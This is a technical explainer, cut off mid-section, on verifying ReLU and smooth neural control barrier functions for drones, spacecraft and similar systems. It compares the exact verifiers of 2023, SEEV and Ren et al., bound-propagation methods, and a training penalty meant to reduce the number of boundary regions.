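# Training neural controllers to be cheaper to verify

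## Neural controllers, safety certificates and activation regions

A neural controller is a neural network that chooses the control input of a physical system, such as the turn rate of a drone or the thrust of a spacecraft. The term also covers a control law that uses a neural network to filter its actions. Good behaviour in simulation is weak evidence that the system is safe, since a simulation visits only some of the states the system could reach. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every state in a region. When it fails, it often returns a counterexample, a state where the property does not hold.

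Proofs of this kind can be slow. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) took 13,906 seconds, nearly four hours, to verify a small network for a spacecraft rendezvous problem. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) call verification the main computational bottleneck and attribute it to the size of the network and the number of variables in the system's state. One response is to write a faster verifier, and another is to train networks that can be verified quickly. Understanding the second requires some control theory and a sense of how a common type of network divides its input space.

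### Keeping a system inside a set

The usual model of a controlled system is

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, x′ is its rate of change, and the vector u is the control input. The function f gives the rate of change when u is zero, and g describes how the input changes that rate. A controller is a rule u = k(x). Substituting it gives the closed-loop system x′ = f(x) + g(x)k(x), in which the state alone determines its rate of change.

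Safety means that the state never enters a forbidden region. Checking this directly would require following every trajectory forever, so control theorists reason about sets instead. A set is forward invariant for a closed loop if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. A set is control invariant if some controller makes it forward invariant. The set of all permitted states is usually not control invariant. For example, a car doing 100 km/h one metre from a wall is in a permitted state, but it cannot brake in time to avoid the wall. The task is to find a smaller set of permitted states that the system can stay in.

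A barrier function b describes such a set by assigning each state x a number b(x). The set consists of the states where b(x) ≥ 0, and the states where b(x) = 0 form the safety boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the central result to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. If b is smooth and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when b′ ≥ 0 at every boundary state. By the chain rule, b′ is the gradient of b multiplied by f(x) + g(x)u. We can therefore check whether each boundary state has an input u that keeps b from decreasing, instead of analysing infinitely long trajectories.

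A barrier function is a kind of certificate, a function of the state whose properties, once proved, imply that the system is safe or stable. The classic certificate for stability is the Lyapunov function, which is positive everywhere except at the target state and decreases along every trajectory.

Zhang and colleagues supply a small example that is worth working through in full. The state has two variables and the input is a single number:

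x₁′ = x₁ + u

x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂

The permitted states form a disc of radius 3 around the origin, and the candidate barrier function is b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. The states with b(x) ≥ 0 fill a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The diamond lies inside the disc, so all its states are permitted. It is harder to see whether the system can stay in the diamond, because the input acts directly only on x₁ and can influence x₂ only through x₁.

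### Safety filters

A barrier function is also useful while the machine runs. Ames and colleagues extend the boundary condition to the interior of the set by requiring that at every state some input satisfies

b′ ≥ −α(b(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set b may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. A safety filter takes the input k(x) that some other controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest input that meets this condition. Finding the nearest input is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints, and a computer can solve a small one at every time step.

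At the state (0.5, 0.25) in the diamond, b = 0.25. Both variables are positive, so b = 1 − x₁ − x₂ and its rate of change is −(x₁ + u) − (−x₁ + 5x₂) = −u − 5x₂, which equals −u − 1.25 at this state. With α(b) = b, the filter requires −u − 1.25 ≥ −0.25, or u ≤ −1. If the original controller outputs u = −3, the filter leaves it unchanged, but if it outputs u = 0, the filter changes it to −1.

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew a filter from this family on the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet, with a human pilot as the proposing controller. Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, the filter enforced limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Their barrier function is not a neural network, and their filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic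 program. Still, the work shows why filters appeal to people who work with neural networks. The guarantee rests on the barrier function and the filter, so the proposing controller can be anything, including a huge, opaque network.

The network under verification may be the controller, the certificate, or both, and the choice changes what a failed check means. Zhang and colleagues trained a barrier function b with 32 neurons for a drone that must avoid a tree trunk. With the drone's nominal controller fixed in place, a general-purpose solver rejected b and returned a state very close to the boundary, where the controller would make b fall at a rate of 1.30. At that same state, doing nothing (u = 0) would make b rise slightly. The barrier function was sound, and a filter would have corrected the controller's fault. Their own verifier, which checks only whether some safe input exists, passed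 b.

A real actuator has a maximum force, so the safe input must also exist within a bounded range. A barrier function that works with unlimited thrust may not work with the thruster on board.

### Activation patterns and activation regions

Most work on exact verification of neural barrier functions concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is considered on when the result is positive, off when it is negative, and both when it is zero.

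The diamond function is a ReLU network with four neurons in one layer. Since |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), and likewise for x₂,

b(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The neurons are numbered 1 to 4 in that order. The activation pattern of a state is the list of which neurons are on and off, and an activation region is the set of states that share a pattern. Within a region, each neuron either always passes its sum along unchanged or always contributes nothing, so the network is an affine function, meaning linear plus a constant. Each region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides.

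Four neurons allow 2⁴ = 16 conceivable patterns, but only four have regions with any area, and those regions are the quadrants of the plane. The other twelve require some neuron's sum to be exactly zero. Eight of these occur only along half of an axis, and four only at the origin. Each quadrant has a different formula for b and a different set of inputs that stop b from falling on the boundary.

| Quadrant | Neurons on | b(x) | b′ | Safe inputs on the edge |
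|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | 1 and 3 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | −u − 5x₂ | u ≤ −5x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 and 3 | 1 + x₁ − x₂ | u + 2x₁ − 5x₂ | u ≥ 5x₂ − 2x₁ |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 and 4 | 1 + x₁ + x₂ | u + 5x₂ | u ≥ −5x₂ |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 and 4 | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | −u − 2x₁ + 5x₂ | u ≤ 5x₂ − 2x₁ |

Each of the four quadrants meets the safety boundary along one edge of the diamond. A region that meets the boundary is called a boundary region. The edges join at the four corners, where the formula for b changes and its graph has a kink. Such a meeting place is called a hinge, a term from *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024). *SEEV* calls the boundary regions "boundary hyperplanes".

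As networks get larger, the number of conceivable patterns grows exponentially, while the number of boundary regions stays comparatively small. A network with 64 ReLU neurons has 2⁶⁴ conceivable patterns, about 18 quintillion. Zhang and colleagues counted 58 boundary regions in 2023 for one such network on the two-variable Darboux benchmark. Since Nagumo's condition concerns only the boundary, an exact verifier can ignore regions that don't touch it.

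### The corner at (0, 1)

On the diamond's upper right edge, any u ≤ −5x₂ is safe, and on the upper left edge, any u ≥ 5x₂ − 2x₁ is safe. If u is unbounded, such an input exists at every point of both edges, however close to the top corner. The lower edges work the same way. A verifier that checked only the interiors of the four regions would therefore approve the diamond.

At the corner (0, 1) both conditions apply. The right edge requires u ≤ −5 and the left edge requires u ≥ 5, so no u satisfies both. A direct calculation confirms that this failure is not an artefact of the two formulas. At (0, 1), x₂ changes at rate 5 whatever the input, and x₁ changes at rate u. After a short time t the state has moved to roughly (ut, 1 + 5t), where b is about −(|u| + 5)t. This is negative for every u, so the state leaves the diamond at once.

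The problem also affects trajectories that start at other points. Inside the diamond |x₁| is at most 1, so once x₂ exceeds 1/5, the term 5x₂ outweighs −x₁ and x₂ must grow. Suppose the state starts at (0.5, 0.5), on the upper right edge, and the controller always applies the borderline safe input u = −5x₂. The state then moves up the edge, with x₂′ = 6x₂ − 1, and after about 0.15 units of time it reaches the corner, where no safe input exists.

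An input limit would have exposed the fault sooner. If the actuator allows only |u| ≤ 4, there is no safe input on the right edge above x₂ = 0.8 or on the left edge above x₂ = 2/3.

Many kinks are harmless, though, because a kink causes a problem only if no single input is safe for every region that meets there. At the side corner (1, 0), the upper edge requires u ≤ 0 and the lower edge requires u ≤ −2, so u = −2 satisfies both. Zhang and colleagues trained another barrier function for the same system and examined the kink at (−0.19, 2.91), where four activation regions meet. In all four, a negative input pushes b upwards, so a large enough negative input is safe in all of them.

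Kinks must therefore be checked too, and random sampling is a poor way to check them because they occupy no area, so a sample will almost never land on one. Giving ReLU a fixed slope at zero and treating b as smooth does not work either. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that the smooth form of Nagumo's condition does not apply to such a function, and the diamond is an example. At (1, 0), neurons 3 and 4 cancel whatever slope they share, which leaves the condition u ≤ −1. The value u = −1.5 satisfies this condition but moves the state in the direction (−0.5, −1), out of the diamond.

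The extra work caused by the kinks depends on whether the controller is fixed. Ren and colleagues study the closed loop x′ = f(x), with no input left to choose. They prove that it suffices to check each full-dimensional boundary region, including its borders, so the hinges need no separate checks. In the diamond, a fixed controller has one value of u at (0, 1), and that value must violate the condition of at least one of the two upper edges, so a check that includes the endpoints finds the violation. When u is still free, each edge can pass with a different input, so the verifier must separately check whether one input works for all the regions at the hinge.

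### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier may prove the property, report a violation, or give up. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) labels these answers "holds", "violated" and "unknown". It calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the answer is "holds", and complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead includes genuine counterexamples in the definition of soundness, and requires a complete verifier to always produce a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Safety depends on soundness under either definition, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous controller. Incompleteness only means that some safe controllers are not approved.

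The diamond network shows how a verifier can be sound but incomplete. The claim that b(x) ≥ −2 for all states with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1 is true, because b is never below −1 on that square. Interval arithmetic, a fast method, computes the range of each neuron separately. Each of the four outputs lies between 0 and 1, so b is at least 1 − 4 = −3. That bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, so the verifier has to return "unknown". The bound is loose because it allows ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁) to equal 1 together, which never happens.

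The square can be split into its four quadrants. In each quadrant two neurons output zero throughout, so the bound becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which proves the claim. This method, called branch and bound, splits the region until bounds that are quick to compute are tight enough. The proof here takes four computations instead of one. With many neurons the splitting can go on for a very long time, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

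The dynamics of controlled systems make verification harder. When f is a polynomial, Ren and colleagues can check the condition on each region with a solver that is sound and complete. When f contains sines or exponentials, they use dReal, a solver that works up to a small numerical tolerance. The condition is proved if dReal finds no violation, but a possible violation it reports may be an effect of the tolerance. Vertovec and colleagues deliberately give up completeness by replacing the true condition with a stricter linear one that takes much less computation to check. They then refine the regions where the stricter condition fails.

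A sound verifier, whatever its algorithm, proves properties of a mathematical model of the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that the proof may not hold for the deployed network, whose arithmetic can differ from that assumed in the proof.

### Three quantities behind the word "cheaper"

A claim that a method makes verification easier can mean three different things, and published results often cover only one or two of them.

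The first quantity is the work needed for one verifier call, measured in seconds or subproblems, which depends on both the network and the verifier. In *SEEV*, Zhang and colleagues report that for one drone network with four layers of 16 neurons, their new verifier took 0.65 seconds, against 36.7 seconds for the verifier of 2023. Both verifiers checked the same network, so the difference is not due to training. A region penalty is meant to reduce the work through training. It pushes states near the safety boundary towards similar activation patterns, which leaves fewer regions for any verifier to visit.

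The number of verifier calls depends on the training method. Verifying only after training has finished takes one call, while counterexample-guided retraining, which alternates training with verification and adds each counterexample to the training data, may take dozens. In the *SEEV* experiments with this method, training lasts at most 50 epochs (passes through the data), and the verifier runs after an epoch only if the network already correctly classifies a set of sample states as safe or unsafe.

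Another factor is the chance that a trained network passes verification at all. On the Darboux benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained twelve networks without counterexamples, and none produced a barrier function that passed. When they trained with counterexamples, seven of twelve did. The runs are few, but the difference in success rate is large. It has no bearing on how long a single verifier call takes. The choice of verifier also affects the chance of passing, since an incomplete verifier will reject some safe networks.

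If each training run makes N verifier calls averaging c seconds each, and a run succeeds with probability p, then repeating independent runs until one succeeds takes about N·c/p seconds of verification. A training method that halves c but lowers p from 0.9 to 0.3 increases this total by 50%.

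## What an exact verifier spends its time on

An exact verifier for a ReLU barrier function first finds every boundary region and then checks that the system can stay in the set from each one. In the published measurements, finding the regions takes most of the time, even though the system's dynamics come in only at the second stage. So whether a network with fewer boundary regions is faster to verify depends on how the verifier searches for them.

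### The 2023 verifier

Zhang and colleagues (2023) first divide the state space into a grid of boxes. For each box, they compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on b by bound propagation, which passes the whole box through the network layer by layer. If both bounds have the same sign, the verifier discards the box, because b is never zero there. The remaining boxes cover the safety boundary, but they usually include some that don't touch it, because the bounds are loose.

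The verifier then lists the activation patterns that each remaining box might contain. It uses interval arithmetic to compute a range for every neuron's weighted sum over the box. A neuron is on throughout the box if its range lies above zero, off throughout if its range lies below zero, and undecided if its range includes both signs. A box with k undecided neurons has 2ᵏ candidate patterns. For each candidate, the verifier solves a linear program, a problem with only linear constraints, to check whether the box contains a state with that pattern where b(x) = 0. The candidates for which such a state exists are the boundary regions. The verifier then searches for the hinges, where several boundary regions meet.

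For the diamond function b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, the box with |x₁| ≤ 0.1 and 0.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.1 surrounds the top corner. Interval arithmetic puts b between −0.3 and 0.1, a range that includes zero, so the verifier keeps the box. Neuron 3 is on, neuron 4 is off, and neurons 1 and 2 are undecided, which gives four candidate activation patterns. Two correspond to the upper quadrants. The other two, with neurons 1 and 2 both on or both off, fit only states where x₁ is exactly zero.

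To check a region, the verifier has to show that every boundary state in it has some permitted u that makes b′ non-negative. Inside the region the network is affine, b(x) = w·x + c, so b′ = w·(f(x) + g(x)u). Solvers are better at finding one state with a given property than at proving a statement of the form "for every x there is a u", so Zhang and colleagues use Farkas' lemma. If no u satisfies a set of linear inequalities, then some weighted sum of those inequalities, with non-negative weights, is a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. The solver looks for a state x together with such weights. If it finds them, x is a counterexample, and if none exist, the region passes. A separate program checks that the region's part of the boundary contains only permitted states.

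The verifier can skip much of this work in easy cases. Without input limits, a region can fail only at states where the input has no effect on b, that is, where w·g(x) = 0. Anywhere else, a large enough input in the right direction keeps b from falling. If g is also constant, computing w·g once may be enough to check the whole region. In the drone problem, the input only turns the drone, so with unlimited turning a region passes if b changes with the heading.

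The verifier solves a separate program for each hinge. It looks for an input that moves the state into an adjoining region, or along that region's border, without lowering the value of b given by that region's formula. The state is a counterexample only if no such input exists for any adjoining region.

### Region counts and times

The table gives some of the 2023 measurements. In the spacecraft problem, one craft must stay within a range of distances from another. The eight-variable system is a standard test of how well a method scales.

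| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Boundary regions | Finding them (s) | Checking them (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 of 32 | 58 | 8.35 | 6.28 |
| Darboux | 2 | 2 of 48 | 58 | 13.69 | 0.19 |
| Darboux | 2 | 2 of 512 | 1,150 | 619.10 | 0.75 |
| Drone | 3 | 1 of 128 | 5,695 | 169.51 | 15.56 |
| Drone | 3 | 2 of 64 | 6,545 | 11,730.28 | 18.22 |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 3 of 16 | 32,937 | 1,261.60 | 501.06 |
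| Spacecraft | 6 | 3 of 32 | 207,405 | 12,108.11 | 1,798.08 |
| Eight-variable | 8 | 1 of 8 | 98 | 3.70 | 0.02 |
| Eight-variable | 8 | 1 of 16 | 37 | 35.05 | 0.00 |

Verifying the drone network with two layers of 64 neurons took 11,749 seconds. Finding the regions took all but 18 of those seconds, so checking them faster would have saved almost no time.

The number of regions does not explain the times either. The spacecraft network with three layers of 16 has five times as many boundary regions as that drone network, but verifying it took 1,763 seconds, less than a sixth as long. On the eight-variable system, the network with 37 regions took nine times as long as the one with 98. Two Darboux networks have 58 regions each, yet checking alone took 6.28 seconds for one and 0.19 seconds for the other.

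The two drone networks in the table both have 128 neurons. The two-layer network has only 15% more boundary regions than the other, yet it took 63 times as long to verify. The extra time probably went to candidates that the linear programs rejected, which the region count leaves out. In the first layer, each neuron's sum is an affine function of the state, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range over a box. From the second layer on, interval arithmetic can give ranges that are too wide, for the same reason that its bound on the diamond function was loose.

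Suppose a second-layer neuron computes the sum 1.5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), and the box allows |x₁| ≤ 1. The sum never drops below 0.5, so the neuron is always on, but interval arithmetic returns the range from −0.5 to 1.5. The verifier therefore treats the neuron as undecided, which doubles the number of candidate patterns, although the added patterns can't occur. Ten such neurons multiply the number by 1,024. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that loose bounds contribute to the effect of depth, and suggest that tighter ones would reduce it.

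They name the number of state variables as the most important factor overall. A grid with ten slices per variable has 1,000 boxes for the three-variable drone, a million for the six-variable spacecraft and 100 million for the eight-variable system. This growth is a good reason to expect verification to be difficult in high dimensions, but the drone network with two layers of 64 neurons shows that loose bounds in a deep network can matter more than three extra variables.

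### SEEV's search along the boundary

*SEEV* (Zhang et al., 2024) replaces the grid with a search that finds one boundary region and then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has visited them all. The search can reach every region only if the boundary is connected, so *SEEV* considers the connected piece that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, which a trajectory would have to cross to reach an unsafe state. If there are several such pieces, it repeats the search for each.

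The verifier finds the first region by bisection. It starts with an unsafe sample where b is negative and a safe sample where b is positive. Since b is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere on the line between them. The verifier takes the midpoint, finds its activation pattern, and solves a linear program to check whether the region with that pattern meets the boundary. If it does not, the verifier repeats this on the half of the line where b changes sign.

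The rest is a breadth-first search, which explores all the neighbours of one region before moving further out. For each neuron in a boundary region, the verifier solves a linear program to check whether the region contains a state where b = 0 and the neuron's sum is also zero. If it does, the boundary crosses into a neighbouring region, and the verifier flips that neuron in the pattern and adds the new pattern to a queue. The new region is certain to meet the boundary, because the neuron outputs zero at that state whether it counts as on or off, so the state belongs to both regions and b is zero in both. The search therefore visits only regions that meet the boundary, whereas the 2023 verifier had to generate candidates and discard most of the wrong ones afterwards.

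The cost is easy to estimate. Each boundary region needs one linear program to confirm that it meets the boundary, and one more per neuron to look for crossings. With N boundary regions and m neurons, the search solves about

N(1 + m)

linear programs. The count leaves out the bisection, the hinges and the safety checks, and it assumes that the verifier recognises a pattern it has already processed.

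The diamond is a slightly awkward example because its neurons switch in pairs, whereas two neurons in a trained network will rarely switch at exactly the same place. To get from the upper right quadrant to the upper left, the search has to turn neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on. It flips only one neuron at a time, so on the way it passes through a pattern that exists only where x₁ = 0. Each corner adds two such patterns, so the search visits 12 patterns instead of 4 and solves about 12 × 5 = 60 linear programs.

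For the larger of the two spacecraft networks in *SEEV*, which has 4,918 boundary regions and 32 neurons, the formula gives about 162,000 linear programs. For a drone network with 5,778 regions and 128 neurons, it gives about 745,000. The verifier finished the drone network in 20.6 seconds, or 28 microseconds per program if it solved them all. That is implausibly fast for a linear-programming solver, so the implementation probably skips most of the programs. Zhang and colleagues describe a shortcut that encloses each region in a box and tests the box first. The formula is best read as an upper limit on the number of programs, proportional to N.

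### Cheap tests before exact ones

Once SEEV's verifier has the list of regions, it starts with the easy conditions. It first determines whether the boundary lies among the permitted states, then checks the regions, and finally the hinges. Within each stage, it tries a simple sufficient condition before an exact program.

For regions, the verifier can skip the search over inputs if each input has its own symmetric limit, |uᵢ| ≤ dᵢ. b′ is then largest when every input is at whichever end of its range increases b′. This maximum is w·f(x) plus the sum of dᵢ|(w·g(x))ᵢ|, and the solver only has to minimise it over x. When f and g make the problem nonlinear, the verifier can fall back on dReal, a solver that works up to a small numerical tolerance.

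The verifier can try two quick tests at a hinge. If b rises in every adjoining region with no input, u = 0 is safe. If inputs are unlimited and one of them pushes b in the same direction in every adjoining region, a large enough value of that input is safe. At the diamond's side corner (1, 0), a negative u raises b on both sides, so the second test passes. At the top corner, the two edges need inputs of opposite sign. Both quick tests fail, so the verifier has to solve the exact program, which finds the fault.

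These tests matter because listing the hinges can be slow. The algorithm tries groups of two regions, then three, and so on up to the number of state variables. But in nine of the eleven networks that Zhang and colleagues timed, the hinges took no measurable time. In the other two, the spacecraft networks, they took about a quarter of the total time.

### How much the new verifier saved

The table below compares the two verifiers on the same networks.

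| Problem | Hidden layers | Boundary regions | 2023 verifier (s) | SEEV's verifier (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 of 256 | 15 | 315 | 2.5 | 126× |
| Darboux | 2 of 512 | 15 | 631 | 3.3 | 191× |
| Drone | 2 of 16 | 86 | 16.0 | 0.41 | 39× |
| Drone | 1 of 128 | 5,778 | 207 | 20.6 | 10× |
| Spacecraft | 2 of 8 | 2,200 | 179 | 9.8 | 18× |
| Spacecraft | 4 of 8 | 4,918 | 298.7 | 60.1 | 5× |
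| Eight-variable | 4 of 16 | 3,984 | over 3 hours | 22.4 | over 480× |

Excluding the eight-variable system, where the 2023 verifier timed out while working through its grid, the speedup is largest for big networks with few boundary regions. On the larger spacecraft network, the speedup falls to a factor of five (60.1 seconds against 298.7).

The time SEEV's verifier takes per region also varies much less between networks. On the eight measured networks with more than 50 boundary regions, it took between 4 and 12 milliseconds per region. The 2023 verifier took from about 13 milliseconds per region on one drone network to 1.8 seconds on another.

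In 2023 Zhang and colleagues verified a Darboux network with two layers of 256 neurons, which had 402 boundary regions, in 322 seconds. The network of the same size in *SEEV* has only 15 boundary regions, but the old verifier still needed 315 seconds for it. With two layers of 512 neurons, the old verifier took 620 seconds for the 2023 network, which had 1,150 boundary regions, and 631 seconds for the *SEEV* network, which has 15. The computers differed somewhat, but if both papers counted regions in the same way, removing more than 95% of the boundary regions saved the old verifier practically no time on this benchmark. Training for fewer regions helps when the verifier works along the boundary, but it may not help when the verifier spends its time on a grid.

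### When the controller is fixed

For a closed loop x′ = f(x), Ren and colleagues showed that hinges need no separate checks, which can save a lot of work. If n regions meet at a point, a verifier that treats each group of regions separately may have to consider up to 2ⁿ − 1 groups. With their result, it needs at most n checks, one for each region that contains a full-sized piece of the boundary.

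This is possible because f is continuous. If w·f(x) ≥ 0 holds along one region's piece of the boundary right up to a kink, it also holds at the kink. The same is true for the other regions that meet there, so the direction of motion at the kink satisfies all of their inequalities. Ren and colleagues use a theorem from nonsmooth analysis to show that this condition is also necessary, meaning that if it fails for any region, some trajectory leaves the set.

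The argument fails when the verifier still has to choose u. A controller that satisfied the conditions on both edges at the diamond's top corner would have to jump by at least 10 there, so f(x) + g(x)k(x) would not be continuous. One workaround is to fix a continuous controller first and verify the closed loop, but the result then applies only to that controller, as it did with the drone's nominal controller.

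The search resembles SEEV's, with bisection to a first region and then steps to its neighbours. It adds a test that the boundary piece in each region has dimension n − 1, where n is now the number of state variables. In the diamond, this rules out the patterns that exist only at x₁ = 0, because each of them touches the boundary at a single point. The test solves two linear programs for every inequality that describes the piece, and there is roughly one inequality per neuron, so each candidate requires about 2m programs before the search for neighbours begins. To find the neighbours, the algorithm first deletes redundant inequalities, which leaves only the region's actual faces to try.

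Ren and colleagues timed their method against the 2023 verifier but not against SEEV's. On a three-variable system with two layers of 32 neurons, their method took 80 seconds, while the older one took 1,132 seconds without reaching a verdict. On a two-variable system, their method was faster for six of seven networks and slightly slower for the seventh (205 seconds against 198). It also returned a definite answer in every case, including proofs that some barrier functions were invalid. They argue that the older method cannot provide such proofs when it relies on optimisation, because its condition for the inside of a region excludes the border. Optimisation solvers cannot handle that exclusion, so the border has to be included, and any failure found that way is inconclusive.

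The hard cases still took hours. A network with two layers of 24 neurons took 22,571 seconds, a little over six hours, on a four-variable linear system, and one with two layers of 12 took 31,113 seconds on a six-variable nonlinear system. Both barrier functions were invalid. One bad region is enough to show this, but the algorithm lists all the regions before it checks any. Removing the hinges does not reduce the number of regions, and the time also grew steeply with width. On the four-variable system, networks with one layer of 16, 32 and 48 neurons took 10, 88 and 9,993 seconds.

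### Splitting the state space instead

All of these methods depend on ReLU, because a network built from tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, has no activation regions to list. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks on the Darboux benchmark, each with two layers of 32 neurons. Their verifier finished checking the ReLU network in 15 seconds, but general-purpose solvers did not finish checking either of the smooth networks in three hours.

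Other verifiers divide up the state space instead of the network's regions. On each piece they compute bounds on b, its gradient and the dynamics, and combine them into a lower bound on b′ for the best available input. If that bound is high enough, the whole piece passes; otherwise they split it into smaller pieces, where the bounds are tighter. This is also branch and bound, and it works for both ReLU and smooth networks.

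Ordinary bound propagation bounds a network's output, but b′ also depends on the network's gradient, which is harder to bound. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a general solution. alpha-beta-CROWN adds the chain-rule steps that compute the gradient to the network's computation graph, then bounds the gradient like any other output.

The chain rule multiplies quantities that are each known only within limits, and products are not linear. Vertovec and colleagues handle them with McCormick relaxation. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

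pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀,

and the right-hand side is linear in p and q. The upper limits on p and q supply a second inequality of the same kind. Repeating this layer by layer gives linear limits on the whole gradient, and one more round combines the gradient with the dynamics. The gap between pq and its bound shrinks as the piece shrinks, which is why splitting helps.

Vertovec and colleagues divide the space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. The safety condition mixes the state variables, so cuts parallel to the axes often fit it poorly. When the result for a simplex is inconclusive, the verifier cuts that simplex in two across its longest edge. It also checks the filter's condition b′ ≥ −α(b) throughout the set, not only on its boundary.

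Their running time is the number of pieces examined times the time each one takes. The number of pieces can vary widely even between networks of the same size. Of two tanh networks with two layers of 64 neurons, trained for different systems, one needed 1,432 pieces and 1.66 seconds, and the other needed 3,026,098 pieces and 2,147 seconds. Each piece took about a millisecond in both cases. A larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128, needed only 9,142 pieces, but each took about 16 milliseconds. The mesh is finest where b or the safety condition is close to zero, because even small errors in the bounds matter there. A network that satisfies the condition by a wide margin should therefore need fewer pieces, regardless of how many kinks it has.

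*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses boxes. Its method, LightCROWN, builds on CROWN, a family of bound-propagation techniques, and improves it by using exact limits on each neuron's slope where the standard method approximates them. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which peaks at z = 0 and falls off on both sides, so its minimum over any interval is at the end further from zero. If z lies between 1 and 2, for instance, the slope lies between 0.07 and 0.42.

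The verifier starts from a uniform grid and keeps the boxes that seem to contain the boundary. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, six slices per variable already give 46,656 boxes. When a box fails, the verifier halves it along every dimension, so one failed quadrotor box becomes 64. The simplex method splits a piece into two, regardless of the number of dimensions.

LightCROWN's way of choosing boxes also weakens the guarantee. It keeps a box only if b has different signs at some of its corners. A boundary that enters and leaves through the same face can leave b with the same sign at every corner, so the verifier would never examine that box. Zhang and colleagues assume that b is roughly monotonic within each box, which makes this unlikely but does not rule it out. The 2023 verifier used guaranteed bounds on b at this step, so it could not miss a box.

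The main result is the share of boxes certified, and a share below 100% is not a proof of safety. No verifier certified every box in any of the 24 reported combinations of system, training method and safety margin. The best figure was 99.3%, for a pendulum. When a box still fails after the maximum number of splits, the algorithm returns "UNSAFE", although the bounds may just be too loose.

The new slope limits helped most on the quadrotor. With ordinary training and no extra safety margin, the share certified rose from 48.8% to 71.2%, and the time fell from 425 to 264 seconds. The gain disappeared with a positive margin. On a model of a car, LightCROWN certified 47.9% of the boxes, compared with 50.5% for its CROWN baseline. Its final bounds must therefore be looser than the baseline's on some boxes, even though Zhang and colleagues state that its limits on the gradient are never looser.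 In a separate test with wider networks, LightCROWN certified more boxes than competing methods but was not clearly faster.

The same experiments show that retraining a network can change the result from the same verifier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the quadrotor network adversarially, on states shifted in the direction that most damages the safety condition. With no extra margin, LightCROWN then certified 92.8% of the boxes instead of 71.2%, but verification took 903 seconds instead of 264.

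## Penalising varied activation patterns along the safety boundary

SEEV's verifier takes longer when a network has more boundary regions, so Zhang and colleagues also try to reduce the number of these regions during training. They add the region penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

The region count would not work as a loss term because it is a whole number, and small changes to the network's weights usually don't change it, so gradient descent would have no useful gradient. The region penalty is a smooth substitute for the count, though the two don't always rise and fall together.

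### The three parts of the loss

Training minimises a weighted sum over a set of sample states,

λ₁C + λ₂F + λ₃R,

where C is a correctness term, F is a feasibility term and R is the region penalty.

The correctness term concerns the sign of b. The barrier function should be positive where the system may start and negative in the forbidden region, so

C = 100 · (mean of max(0, ε − b(x)) over starting states) + 100 · (mean of max(0, ε + b(x)) over forbidden states),

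with a small margin ε. If ε is 0.1, a starting state with b = 0.3 costs nothing and one with b = −0.2 costs 0.3. Permitted states outside the starting region appear in neither mean, which leaves training free to place the boundary anywhere between the two regions.

For the feasibility term F, training solves a small safety-filter problem at each sample, finding the input u closest to the nominal controller's input, subject to b′ + s ≥ 0. The slack s is the amount by which the condition may fail, and a large penalty on s keeps it near zero whenever a suitable input exists. F is the sum of the slack and the squared distance between the two inputs. Even when a safe input exists, F is positive if that input differs from the nominal one, so training favours barrier functions that seldom interfere with the nominal controller. Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient with a software layer that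 differentiates through the solution of a convex optimisation problem.

The published constraint lacks the slack term α(b) that an ordinary safety filter has. Taken literally, it requires that b not decrease at any sample, even deep inside the set, whereas Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary. The conference poster by Zhang and colleagues gives the same formula.

### From activation patterns to a penalty

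Computing the region penalty takes three steps: select the samples near the boundary, sort them into groups, and penalise differences within each group.

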